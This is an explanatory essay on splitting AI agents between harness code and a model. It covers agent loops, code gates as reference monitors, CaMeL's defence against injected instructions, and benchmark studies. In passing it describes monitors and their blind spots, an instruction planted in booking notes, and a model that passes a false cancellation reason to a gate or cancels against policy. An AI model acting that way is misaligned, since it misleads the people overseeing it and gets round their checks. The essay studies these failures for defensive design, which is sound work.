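# Dividing AI agents between deterministic code and a language model, and the failures at the interface

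## What the code does and what the model does in an agent

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or issuing refunds, whereas a simple chatbot only replies with text. An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model reads text and produces text, including requests to use tools. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that builds its input, parses its output, runs the tools and controls the loop that repeats these steps. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as agent = model + harness, and compares the source code of eleven coding agents to find out what the harness contains.

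A model cannot cancel a flight on its own. It can only output a cancellation request, which code must then carry out. At almost every point, designers can either leave a decision to the model or write it into the code. Code gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can test it in advance, but it covers only the cases they anticipated. A model can handle requests nobody anticipated, but it may answer the same request differently on two occasions. Changing the code around the model, called the harness, can also change what the model accomplishes. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports this effect in paired runs of a coding agent with identical model weights, tasks and context capacity.

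### The agent loop

Take an airline whose customer-service agent has four tools: it can read a booking, cancel a booking, charge an $80 change fee and send an email. All but the first have side effects, meaning changes outside the agent. A customer writes that she can no longer fly on Friday and wants to cancel. Her message starts a cycle:

1. The harness builds the context, which is the text the model can see when it produces its next output. It holds the airline's instructions, a description of each tool and its arguments, and the customer's message.
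2. The model produces either a message for the customer or a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Here it requests the booking-reading tool, with her booking number as the argument.
3. The harness parses the output, recognises the tool call and runs it. This is an ordinary database query.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The model's input now includes the cabin class, the time of booking and whether she bought insurance.

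The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request to the model. Once the conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

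The model's only information about the airline's database is what a tool reported and the harness passed on. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the context from the environment state, which consists of the files, running processes and remote records that tool calls act on. The two are not guaranteed to match. The harness also relies on the model, because it receives the customer's wishes only in the form the model gave them. Each point where one relies on the other is an interface.

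The loop takes little code. Barbaste and colleagues found a variant of it in all eleven systems, and the smallest system, Mini-SWE-Agent, is only about 100 lines long. Its reported scores on a standard set of programming tasks are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the scores come from different models and dates. Most of the extra code in the large systems handles safety, error recovery, cost and the user interface.

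### Workflows and agents

The usual terms for what controls the sequence of steps come from Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024). In a workflow, models and tools run along "predefined code paths". In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. Many people call both agents, so "code-driven workflow" and "model-driven workflow" are clearer names. In the first, code fixes which step comes next and calls the model within steps. In the second, the model chooses the next step and when to stop.

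The airline could build either. In a code-driven workflow, code would look up the booking, call the model once to identify what the customer wants, branch on the answer, and call the model again to write the reply. The model-driven version is the loop above, in which the model might start by reading the booking or asking a question, or might send an email nobody planned for. Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. It considered customer support a natural use for agents because conversations can change direction, but noted that code can handle actions such as refunds.

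Most companies build agents that divide control between code and the model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in pilots and surveyed the builders of 86 more agents. Sixteen of the 20 teams had defined the sequence of tasks beforehand. One of them built an agent that helps clinicians request and obtain insurance approval. Code fixes the order of the subtasks (look up the coverage, review medical necessity, identify risks), and the model works freely within each one. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside damage. In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in.

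Those figures are weak evidence about proportions in late 2026, because they date from April to November 2025, models have improved a great deal since, and many of the participants came from the researchers' own networks. The coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026 leave most of the sequence to the model, but the code still exercises some control. Mistral Vibe's harness, for instance, checks limits on turns and spending before each turn, and Hermes's can prevent the model from finishing if it has changed code files without producing fresh evidence that they work. Pi, a deliberately minimal system, has neither a cap on turns nor a check like Hermes's, and runs until the model stops calling tools.

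### Order, rules and approvals

Designers can assign more than the order of steps to either the code or the model. They can also assign the policy, which is the organisation's rules about what the agent may do, and approval, which is the decision to let a particular action go ahead. Each can be assigned separately, so a "workflow" is not necessarily more controlled than an "agent", though people often speak as if it were. For example, a model can choose every step while code enforces every rule, and a rigid sequence of steps can include one where the model alone decides who gets a refund.

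Codex splits its policy between code and the model. Bolin explains that the harness adds text to the context describing the permitted folders and network access and telling the model when to ask the user for permission. A sandbox then restricts the commands that the model runs through Codex's own shell tool. The sandbox does not cover tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services, so those tools need their own guardrails. The same agent can thus have a rule enforced in code for one tool but only stated in the prompt for another. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight systems one quarter apart and saw policy moving out of prompt text and into configuration.

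Approvals are easy to misclassify because a human, a fixed rule or another model may give them. *Tether* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that work in a computer's terminal, reports that many production harnesses have a second model review commands before they run. The harness calls the reviewer each time, but the verdict is a model's judgment and can be wrong in the same ways as other model judgments, even though the review looks like a check in the code on a diagram.

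### The airline agent in two versions

A widely used test for customer-service agents supplies realistic rules for the airline. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) forbids the agent to cancel a trip once the customer has flown any part of it. Otherwise it allows cancellation if at least one of these holds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is for business class;
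- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

Before changing a booking, the agent must also list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. In this example, the airline adds its own rule that a customer who changes a flight pays the $80 fee once, after agreeing to it.

In the first version of the agent, all of this is in the prompt, the instructions at the start of the context. The cancellation tool is policy-permissive, meaning it executes any well-formed call, even one the rules forbid. *τ²-Bench* works this way, and its prompt states that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (October 2026), a test that adds emotional customers, works the same way. Suppose the customer who cannot fly on Friday booked an economy ticket three days ago, without insurance. The model should refuse to cancel it. If the model calls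 the cancellation tool anyway, the tool will cancel the booking.

The second version has the same model, tools and loop, but the rules are in code. A gate is a deterministic check that allows or rejects a tool call the model proposes before the call runs. Here the gate reads the booking record and finds that none of the conditions holds. The harness then adds a refusal and the reason for it to the context, and the model can explain the refusal to the customer. The model still chooses the order of steps, so this remains a model-driven workflow.

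How much of the checking has moved into code depends on where the facts are. The time of booking and the cabin class are in the database. An insured customer's reason for cancelling is in the conversation, and the gate receives it only as an argument that the model filled in. If she wrote that her plans had changed but the model enters "illness", the gate will allow the call. The customer's required confirmation has the same weakness, unless she gives it by pressing a button that the harness records.

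Real systems often fall between the versions. In the original airline test in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the booking system rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but it does not calculate the free baggage allowance. The model must work that out from the rules on membership and cabin class, then enter the number of bags to charge for.

### The reference monitor

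The gate is a modern version of the reference monitor, an idea from computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried about a malicious user who could write programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, other programs or devices against what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson set three conditions for the monitor.

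The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because nobody can trust a check that someone else can alter. The system must always invoke it, for every program, including the operating system. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test to establish that it is correct. The last condition was a response to the operating systems of the day, which had more than 100,000 instructions, nearly all running with full privileges. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate anything of that size.

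*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. It puts the monitor outside the model and treats the model as an untrusted component that may attempt any action. For the airline, tamper-proof means that no tool lets the model edit the rules file. Always invoked means that every cancellation passes through the gate, so the model can't have a general database tool that bypasses it. The size condition favours a separate gate of a few dozen lines over checks scattered through a harness, which can be very large. Codex's harness, for example, has about 1.1 million lines. A second model acting as reviewer fails this condition because nobody can yet analyse a large model closely enough to establish that its verdicts are correct.

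A monitor can meet all three conditions and still allow an action it should block. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the policy expresses what its writers intended and the facts supplied to the monitor are true. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor with a mathematically verified core that is still exposed to both problems. It cannot enforce a rule that the policy omits, and if a compromised directory returns a false address, it will correctly apply its rule to that address. *Kairos* (2026) adds that whether an action is authorised often depends on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand, so a monitor that can only allow or block actions will sometimes block legitimate work or allow an attack. This is less of a problem for the airline, because "cancel this booking" has a clear meaning and a clear target, while a command typed into a terminal may have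 neither.

### Three questions about a failure

Suppose the airline's agent cancels a booking it should have left alone. The model acted against its instructions if the rule and the booking record were both in the context, the customer plainly did not qualify, and the model requested the cancellation anyway. In that case, the direct remedy is a better model.

Did the code accept what it should have refused? The programmer may have forgotten the condition about flights already flown, or the tool may accept a booking number that belongs to someone else. The remedy is better code. In the first version of the agent, whose tool allows cancellations that the policy forbids, the answer is yes for every forbidden cancellation, whatever the answer to the first question.

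A failure can also occur because neither the model nor the code had the information it needed. The database may list Friday's flight as cancelled when the airline has already reinstated it, so the model and the gate both apply the rule correctly to a false fact. A second $80 charge can happen in a similar way if the first payment succeeded but the reply was lost and something retried the payment. A more capable model may help a little by flagging doubtful results, but the more reliable fix is usually a tool interface that reports when a record was last updated or whether a payment went through.

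Alignment, in the broad sense, is the match between what a model does and what the people instructing it intend. By that standard, only a yes to the first question is clearly an alignment failure. Among these failures, a model that counts 24 hours correctly and cancels anyway is far more worrying than one that miscounts. In the other two cases, the model may have done exactly as instructed, given the information it had.

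When engineers add a missing condition to the gate, it blocks the forbidden cancellations, but the model may still be proposing them and may have had the rule in its context all along. Palumbo and colleagues deliberately do not model why an agent attempts an action, so a rejection in their system looks the same whether the model misunderstood the task or followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in a document. Allowed calls don't show why the model made them either. Checking only the outcome can also miss a broken rule. Yao and colleagues score a run by comparing the final database with the correct one, and they note that a model can pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

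A breach can similarly be mistaken for missing information. In the invented illness case, the gate's log shows a valid reason and a correct decision, so an investigator who reads only the log will conclude that the code lacked a fact. The conversation shows that the model had the fact and passed on a different one. To answer the first question, the airline has to keep the model's context from the time of each request, along with the requests that the gate rejected.

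## Who chooses the next step: code-driven and model-driven workflows

The airline's agent has to read a booking before cancelling it, and it should email the customer afterwards. A code-driven workflow sets that order in code, while a model-driven one lets the model choose the order. In a third design, the model writes the whole plan as a program before it receives any data, and an interpreter runs the program as written.

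### Code fixes the sequence

In a code-driven version of the airline agent, the main program might look like this:

```
booking = read_booking(message.booking_number)
intent  = model("Cancellation, change or something else?", message)

if intent == "cancellation":
    outcome = handle_cancellation(booking)
elif intent == "change":
    outcome = handle_change(booking)       # charges the $80 fee once
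else:
    outcome = pass_to_staff(message)

send_email(model("Write a reply to the customer", message, outcome))
```

Here the model only classifies the request and writes the reply, and it can do either badly. If it classifies a change as a cancellation, the code will follow the wrong branch. But the model can't skip the booking lookup, charge the fee twice or finish without replying.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of this kind from Alibaba. Engineers turn an expert's procedure into a program, called a blueprint, and an engine runs it. One blueprint diagnoses Java servers that have run out of memory. It calls the model twice, once to explain the cause and once to suggest a fix, while code collects the evidence and looks up similar cases. Capturing a server's memory briefly freezes the server, so the code first checks that it has stopped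 receiving customer traffic. Before the engineers added this check, about six captures a quarter froze servers that were still receiving traffic, and afterwards none did.

Code can also keep exact records. TravelPlanner is a benchmark in which agents plan trips under many rules, one of which forbids eating at the same restaurant twice. The blueprint stores the restaurants already used and removes them from the list before the model picks the next one. Qiu and colleagues report that the blueprint never repeated a restaurant in 1,000 tasks, while ReAct, a standard model-driven loop running on the same model, repeated restaurants 156 times. The blueprint met every requirement in 35.6% of its plans, compared with 18.0% for ATLAS, a multi-agent system from Google, and 10.4% for ReAct.

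The blueprint had more rules than its competitors, but it also won when their prompts included all of those rules. In that test of 100 tasks, it scored 37.2 and the best competitor 24.5, which suggests that enforcing a rule in code helps more than stating it in a prompt.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, but also that only 54% of plans passed all the commonsense checks, which means hundreds of plans must have broken at least one rule. The blueprint's plans also broke more of the travellers' explicit requirements, such as budgets, than ATLAS's did (336 against 265). The design work had concentrated on the implicit rules, and according to the paper, further checks in the code would close this gap.

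*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument for this design. Looping, branching and counting have exact right answers, and code gets them right every time. A model samples each decision from a probability distribution, so it can get any step wrong. If it picks the right next step with probability *p*, and errors are independent and permanent, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. A better model raises *p*, but a loop written in code repeats the right number of times regardless of the model.

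That formula is too pessimistic for many tasks, because a model can often detect and correct a mistake. It fits best where a step can't be undone or where nobody notices a missing step.

Qi and colleagues also argue that a code-driven workflow keeps the context short. In the usual loop, the context grows with every step. In their design, each model call receives the chain of functions that led to it and a short summary of each finished branch, so the context's length depends on how deeply the calls are nested.

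They tested the idea on three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 86.8% of the tasks in their harness, with at most 15 steps. The same model scores 72.1% on the public leaderboard, with up to 100 steps. The gain is large, but the two results come from different harnesses, so it isn't clear how much of it comes from moving the loop into code.

A code-driven workflow works poorly when it has no branch for a request. Suppose a customer wants to cancel her son's seat, keep her own, and put the refund towards a later flight. The program above would pass her to staff if the model chose "something else". If the model chose "cancellation", the code might cancel both seats. Alibaba's system for sorting Android crashes handles such gaps safely by stopping and reporting when a crash type has no procedure, although a person still has to do the work.

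Some tasks have no known procedure. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the blueprint solved 57% of 30 tasks and ReAct 43%, but both failed on experiments that required discovery, such as those on plant growth and genetics. Qi and colleagues accept that the model may control open-ended research better than code. Their design also gives the model some control, since code can prompt the model to choose the next stage and branch on the answer.

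### The model chooses each step

The model-driven version is just the agent loop, which is even shorter:

```
context = [instructions, tool_descriptions, message]

repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run_tool(output)
        add output and result to context
    else:
        send output to the customer
        stop
```

This program contains nothing about cancellations or fees, and a hotel could use it unchanged. The model could deal with the son's seat by reading the booking, asking which later flight the customer wants, and calling the tools in an order no engineer planned.

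The harness can still limit the number of steps, and a gate can block a forbidden call, but neither makes the model take a step it has left out. If the airline wants an email sent after every cancellation, the prompt can include that instruction, and a good model will nearly always send it. When the model doesn't, there is no tool call for the gate to reject.

A model can also complete every step and get one of them wrong. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of work at Imprint, describes an agent that monitored a chat channel where colleagues posted proposed code changes for review. The agent was supposed to mark the changes that were already merged. It worked well, except that it sometimes marked changes that were still waiting, so nobody reviewed them. The tools ran normally and no warning appeared.

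Imprint's engineers then added an option to let a Python script choose the steps. The script has the same tools and can call a model where useful. They still start every workflow with the model in control, and rewrite the workflow as a script if it proves too slow or unreliable.

### A plan written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a security design. Its purpose is to stop text that an agent reads, such as a malicious email, from changing what the agent does. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

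1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data that the tools return. It writes a Python program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the task involves reading outside text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no access to privileged tools. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model never sees.

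The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. It checks this record against the organisation's policies before each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Suppose a customer writes, "Cancel my Friday flight if I can get a refund." The plan would read the booking, check whether a refund is available, and either cancel or explain why not. If someone has hidden an instruction in the booking notes to refund every other passenger, the interpreter can't carry it out, because the plan has no step for it and data can only determine which of the plan's existing branches runs.

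This guarantee covers the plan's origin but not its quality. Qi and colleagues object that a model-written plan is still a sampled output, so if it leaves out a step, the interpreter will carry out the incomplete plan exactly.

Planning without seeing the data also lowers performance considerably. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates questions about industrial equipment to four specialist agents. Giving every agent the CaMeL design lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The researchers left out the optional security policies, so blocked tool calls don't explain the drop.

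Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, but the program couldn't add one. In other cases, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program used as if it were for the requested dates. The tool interface could prevent the second kind of failure by returning the actual dates in a separate field, so that the program could compare them with the request.

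The plans become much larger when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because a pop-up or an unexpected page can appear at any point. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write fallbacks in advance. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on a benchmark with well-defined tools. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. Even with these fallbacks, the design retained at most 57% of the performance of the best commercial models on OSWorld.

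A model can also write the program once and leave ordinary code to handle every later request. *Compiled AI* (2026) tested this on 400 function-calling tasks. The model produced working code for 384 of them, and the other 16 failed during generation, before deployment. At a million transactions a month, the estimated cost was $555, compared with $22,000 for calling a model each time. This approach works best when requests arrive in a standard form, so the airline would still need a model to understand its customers' messages.

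### A controlled comparison on old COBOL programs

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares two versions of an agent that translates programs into Python from COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments still use. Lwin and Kumar tried to change only whether code or the model controlled the workflow, while most comparisons of these designs change several things at once. Both versions had the same models, prompts, tools and settings. The source programs came from a standard test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines. In one version, code fixed the order of editing, validation and testing, and the rules for retries. In the other, the model chose the tools and decided how to repair failures and when to stop.

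Each program was run repeatedly and scored on four measures. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the translation gives the same output as the original. The second measure is success, which requires the translation to run without errors and pass every test. The other two, the 5th percentile of accuracy and the average accuracy of the worst tenth of runs, describe bad runs.

| Model | Who controls the steps | Accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
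|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

The code-driven runs were more accurate for all three models, but by half a percentage point at most. In the worst runs, their advantage was 0.3 to 1.0 points. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, so differences this small may be due to chance.

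The model-driven runs had the higher success rate every time, by 1.6 to 3.4 points, which matters if the user wants a translation that passes every test. This is probably because the model kept working on failing translations in ways that the fixed retry rules didn't allow. The translations that still failed tended to be slightly worse than the failed translations from the code-driven runs.

The difference in cost is much clearer. For the more complex groups of programs, the model-driven version often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) per successful translation, while the code-driven version used about 400,000 to 700,000. Lwin and Kumar put the largest difference at 3.5 times. They report token use by type of program, not by model, so their figures don't show whether a stronger model wastes fewer tokens. For programs that read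 and write files in sequence, the estimated cost per successful translation was over $140 for the model-driven version and about $40 for the code-driven one.

All three models date from 2025 and are well behind the current frontier. The task also favours a fixed sequence, because every program goes through the same stages and an automatic test can judge the result. The model-driven version's strong performance even on this task counts in its favour, if the budget covers the cost of the tokens.

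### The whole procedure at once, or one step at a time

Customer service is a harder test of control, because customers don't keep to the procedure. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called JourneyBench from procedures in online shopping, telecommunications and loan applications. Each procedure is a graph whose nodes are tasks, such as checking a loan applicant's identity, each with its own instructions and tools. Conditions on the links between nodes determine the next task, so an acceptable risk rating leads to one task and a high rating to another.

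The benchmark's coverage score is zero for any conversation in which the agent's tool calls differ from the expected sequence. If the sequence matches, the score is the share of arguments that the agent filled in correctly. An agent that makes every call in order and gets four of five arguments right scores 0.8, while one that skips an identity check scores 0 even if the customer gets the loan. The final result is the average over all conversations.

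Balaji and colleagues compared two agents on 703 conversations, with a model playing the customer. One agent had the whole procedure and all the tools in a single prompt. The other received the instructions and tools for one node at a time, and after each tool call, code evaluated the conditions and chose the next node. Some conversations went smoothly, while in others a tool failed or the customer lacked necessary information.

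| Model | How it receives the procedure | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | Information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One prompt | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One prompt | 0.720 | 0.326 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Step by step | 0.718 | 0.816 | 0.414 |

With these models, the two designs scored almost the same when nothing went wrong, but the step-by-step design scored higher when something did. The difference was large enough that GPT-4o-mini with the step-by-step design beat the larger GPT-4o with a single prompt overall (0.649 against 0.564).

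In one example, a tool for verifying a telephone customer failed, and the customer asked about a service outage instead. The single-prompt agent answered, although the procedure required verification first. The step-by-step agent couldn't answer because it had no outage tool at that point. The gain may therefore come from hiding the later tools as much as from shortening the prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The scoring also treats every departure from the procedure as equally bad, although many companies would tell an unverified caller about an outage but wouldn't approve an unverified caller's loan.

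The models in this test are now very old. The researchers work for Observe.AI, whose clients use the step-by-step design for more than 6,000 calls a day.

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared a single prompt containing the whole procedure with an orchestrator, a program that tracks the state of the conversation and adds instructions at every turn. They built the orchestrator with LangGraph, a popular framework. Both versions used the same model and handled 200 conversations each in three domains. The single prompt failed less often in all three: 11.5% of conversations against the orchestrator's 24% for travel booking, 0.5% against 9% for technical support, and 5% against 17% for insurance claims. The insurance procedure had 55 nodes, so the advantage wasn't limited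 to short procedures.

Dennis and colleagues had a model rate the conversations on five aspects of quality, while JourneyBench checks the exact sequence of tool calls. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by skipping a mandatory check in a conversation that reads well. The studies also use different orchestrators, and a poor orchestrator can make a good model perform worse. Together, the results suggest that a capable model can follow a long written procedure in ordinary conversations. They don't show how often a current model departs from the required sequence when tools fail, because JourneyBench tested old models and Dennis and colleagues relied on quality ratings.

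### Salesforce adds scripts to its agents

Salesforce, which sells business software, had promoted its Agentforce product as a way to automate work with language models. But in late 2025, The Information reported that the company's executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on these models. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Parulekar's reasons were that the models behave randomly and tend to ignore some instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was retreating from language models and said it was using them more deliberately.

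According to the company's technical guide, a model chose every action in the earlier Agentforce, and the same request could lead to different actions at different times. That made problems hard to reproduce and left auditors without a fixed process to check. Even a simple exchange needed at least three calls to the model. Agents also lost information that customers had already given, or returned to steps they had already finished.

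Salesforce explains that the old system based each decision only on the customer's latest message and kept no lasting record of completed steps. A better model would not have prevented all of these failures, because no model can account for a step that is missing from its context. The harness could have kept a record and still let the model choose the next step, so the failures are weak evidence against model-driven workflows in general.

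The new version became generally available in February 2026. Developers write an agent in Agent Script, a language that combines prompts for the model to interpret with conditions and actions that run as code. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, code checks the amount and the balance, and the model explains any problem to the customer. The company still recommends leaving more to the model in open-ended support and in business processes that keep changing.

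Scripts can also cause errors. The guide warns that one block of code runs again after every tool call, so an action with side effects could repeat if a developer puts it there. Another block, meant for checks after the model replies, doesn't run if the agent shows an action's result directly to the customer.

Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a fixed rule that did harm. One of the company's service agents had started recommending competitors' software, so its developers added a rule against mentioning another company's product. The agent could then no longer help customers connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The developers replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee, which takes judgment to apply.

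Salesforce has a commercial interest in this story because it sells the scripting tools that it presents as the remedy, and Agentforce was on course for more than $500 million in annual sales. The complaints about its earlier product are credible because they are embarrassing, but they also help to sell the new one. The company's accounts include no before-and-after failure rates. Salesforce compares today's agents to interns and expects their scripts to become looser as they prove reliable.

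### Whether better models make fixed workflows unnecessary

Fixed workflows may be temporary. Customers will always make requests that nobody foresaw, and each new branch makes the program longer and harder to maintain. A fixed workflow also wastes a good model's abilities. A model that could sort out the son's seat and the later flight can't do so if the airline's code uses it only to classify a message and write a reply.

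Code written to work around a model's weaknesses also becomes outdated as models improve, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues with an example from the company's own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was running low on context, so engineers made the harness reset the context. When they moved the same harness to Claude Opus 4.5, the problem had disappeared, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* calls the resets "just overhead". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says that part of a designer's job is to work out what to remove as models improve. Anthropic sells a hosted harness and benefits if customers stop maintaining their own, but the code in this example was its own.

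The evidence supports much of this argument. CaMeL's losses came mostly from plans that couldn't respond to what the tools returned. In the COBOL study, letting the model control the steps produced more complete successes. Dennis and colleagues found that the orchestrator made conversations worse. JourneyBench shows little benefit from step-by-step control for GPT-4o when everything goes smoothly.

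However, a context reset is a different kind of code from a step that sends an email after every cancellation. The reset made up for a fault in one model and became pointless when the fault disappeared, whereas the airline will want the email sent whichever model it uses. JourneyBench's step-by-step agent contains both kinds of code. It enforces the company's rule that verification comes before a loan, and it hides the later steps to make up for models that jump ahead. Better models may make the hiding unnecessary, but the company will still need the verification.

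Better models also make fixed workflows easier to build. At Imprint, a coding agent can almost always turn a prompt into a working script on the first attempt. Qiu and colleagues report that people wrote 53 workflows with an agent's help, and more than 90% of them passed a basic test within five rounds of discussion. CaMeL's planning penalty was also smaller for the strongest models. As models improve, engineers can rely on them for more steps, but can also have them write a dependable program for any task that repeats often enough to justify one.

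Cost may keep some workflows in code even if models become almost perfectly reliable. A model has to process its context every time it chooses a step, and the airline pays for that processing even when the next step is obvious.

The choice also depends on how many failures are acceptable. In Dennis and colleagues' insurance test, the better design still failed in 5% of conversations. That may be tolerable for answering questions, but at that rate an insurer handling 10,000 claims a month would have 500 failures. A newer model would probably have fewer, but the insurer would have to measure how many. If a step must always happen, putting it in code is usually simpler than establishing that the model never skips it.

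Doing so doesn't require a fixed path for the whole conversation. Alibaba's framework lets developers combine several operations into one tool, which cut tool calls from 11 to 2 in a retail example. The airline could do the same by having its cancellation tool send the confirmation email. The model could still ask questions, check other flights and deal with the son's seat in whatever order made sense, and every completed cancellation would trigger the email.

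## Checking policy rules in code before an action runs

Building the confirmation email into the cancellation tool makes a required step happen. The airline also has to stop forbidden steps, such as cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify, and a gate can do that. A gate is a function of three inputs: the tool's name, the arguments the model supplied, and the current state of the database. It returns "allow" or "reject", usually with a reason for a rejection. A gate for the airline's cancellation rules might look like this:

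```
def cancellation_gate(tool_name, arguments, database):
    if tool_name != "cancel_booking":
        return ALLOW
    booking = database.read(arguments.booking_number)
    if booking.any_flight_flown:
        return REJECT("The customer has already flown part of this trip.")
    if (booking.hours_since_booking <= 24
            or booking.cancelled_by_airline
            or booking.cabin == "business"
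            or insurance_covers(booking, arguments.reason)):
        return ALLOW
    return REJECT("The booking meets none of the four conditions.")
```

The function reads the database without changing it and never calls a model. The insurance condition still relies on a reason that the model fills in.

### One forbidden cancellation, three kinds of tool

A customer with an uninsured economy ticket booked three days ago tells the agent that someone at the airline promised her over the phone that she could cancel. The model accepts this and calls the cancellation tool. Whether the ticket is cancelled then depends on the tool.

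A policy-permissive tool checks that the booking exists, marks it cancelled and reports success. The model then tells the customer everything is settled. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong result that raises no exception, warning or other signal.

A self-enforcing tool contains the cancellation rules. It returns an error and leaves the booking alone.

When a gate rejects a tool call, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reason for the rejection in place of the tool's result.

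The model receives much the same information in the last two cases. But a rule inside the tool also covers the airline's website and any other program that uses the tool, so the rule usually belongs there if the airline controls the tool's code. A gate is useful when another company supplies the booking system, or when a rule involves several tools, such as a requirement to read a booking before changing it.

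In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. They found that 67% of the constraints on the request itself were only instructions to the model, with no code to check that it had followed them. At least 268 of these instructions were about form, such as the maximum length of a list, which code can always check.

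### Four gates on 50 airline tasks

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measures the effect of gates on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench, where the tools are policy-permissive. The researchers wrote four gates:

- The cancellation gate blocks cancellations that the policy forbids.
- The baggage gate blocks changes that miscount free bags or remove bags.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
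- The read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

The main tests used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had returned an error. Rerunning the agent does little to fix these failures, because the operator can't tell which runs went wrong.

| Model | Runs per task | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain (points) |
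|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 |
| gpt-4o-mini, replication | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 |
| gpt-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 |

The replication with new random seeds produced almost the same gain, so the result for gpt-4o-mini is unlikely to be luck. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five runs on 26% of the tasks with gates, compared with 8% without them.

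Reddy and colleagues call the gpt-5.2 result suggestive, because they didn't repeat it and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. But Palumbo and colleagues found something similar with several dozen rules of their own and a different model playing the customers. In their airline test, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.5% to 86.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest without the rules, went from 82.5% to 81.0%. The rules blocked its calls on only two of the 50 tasks, so the drop is probably due to chance.

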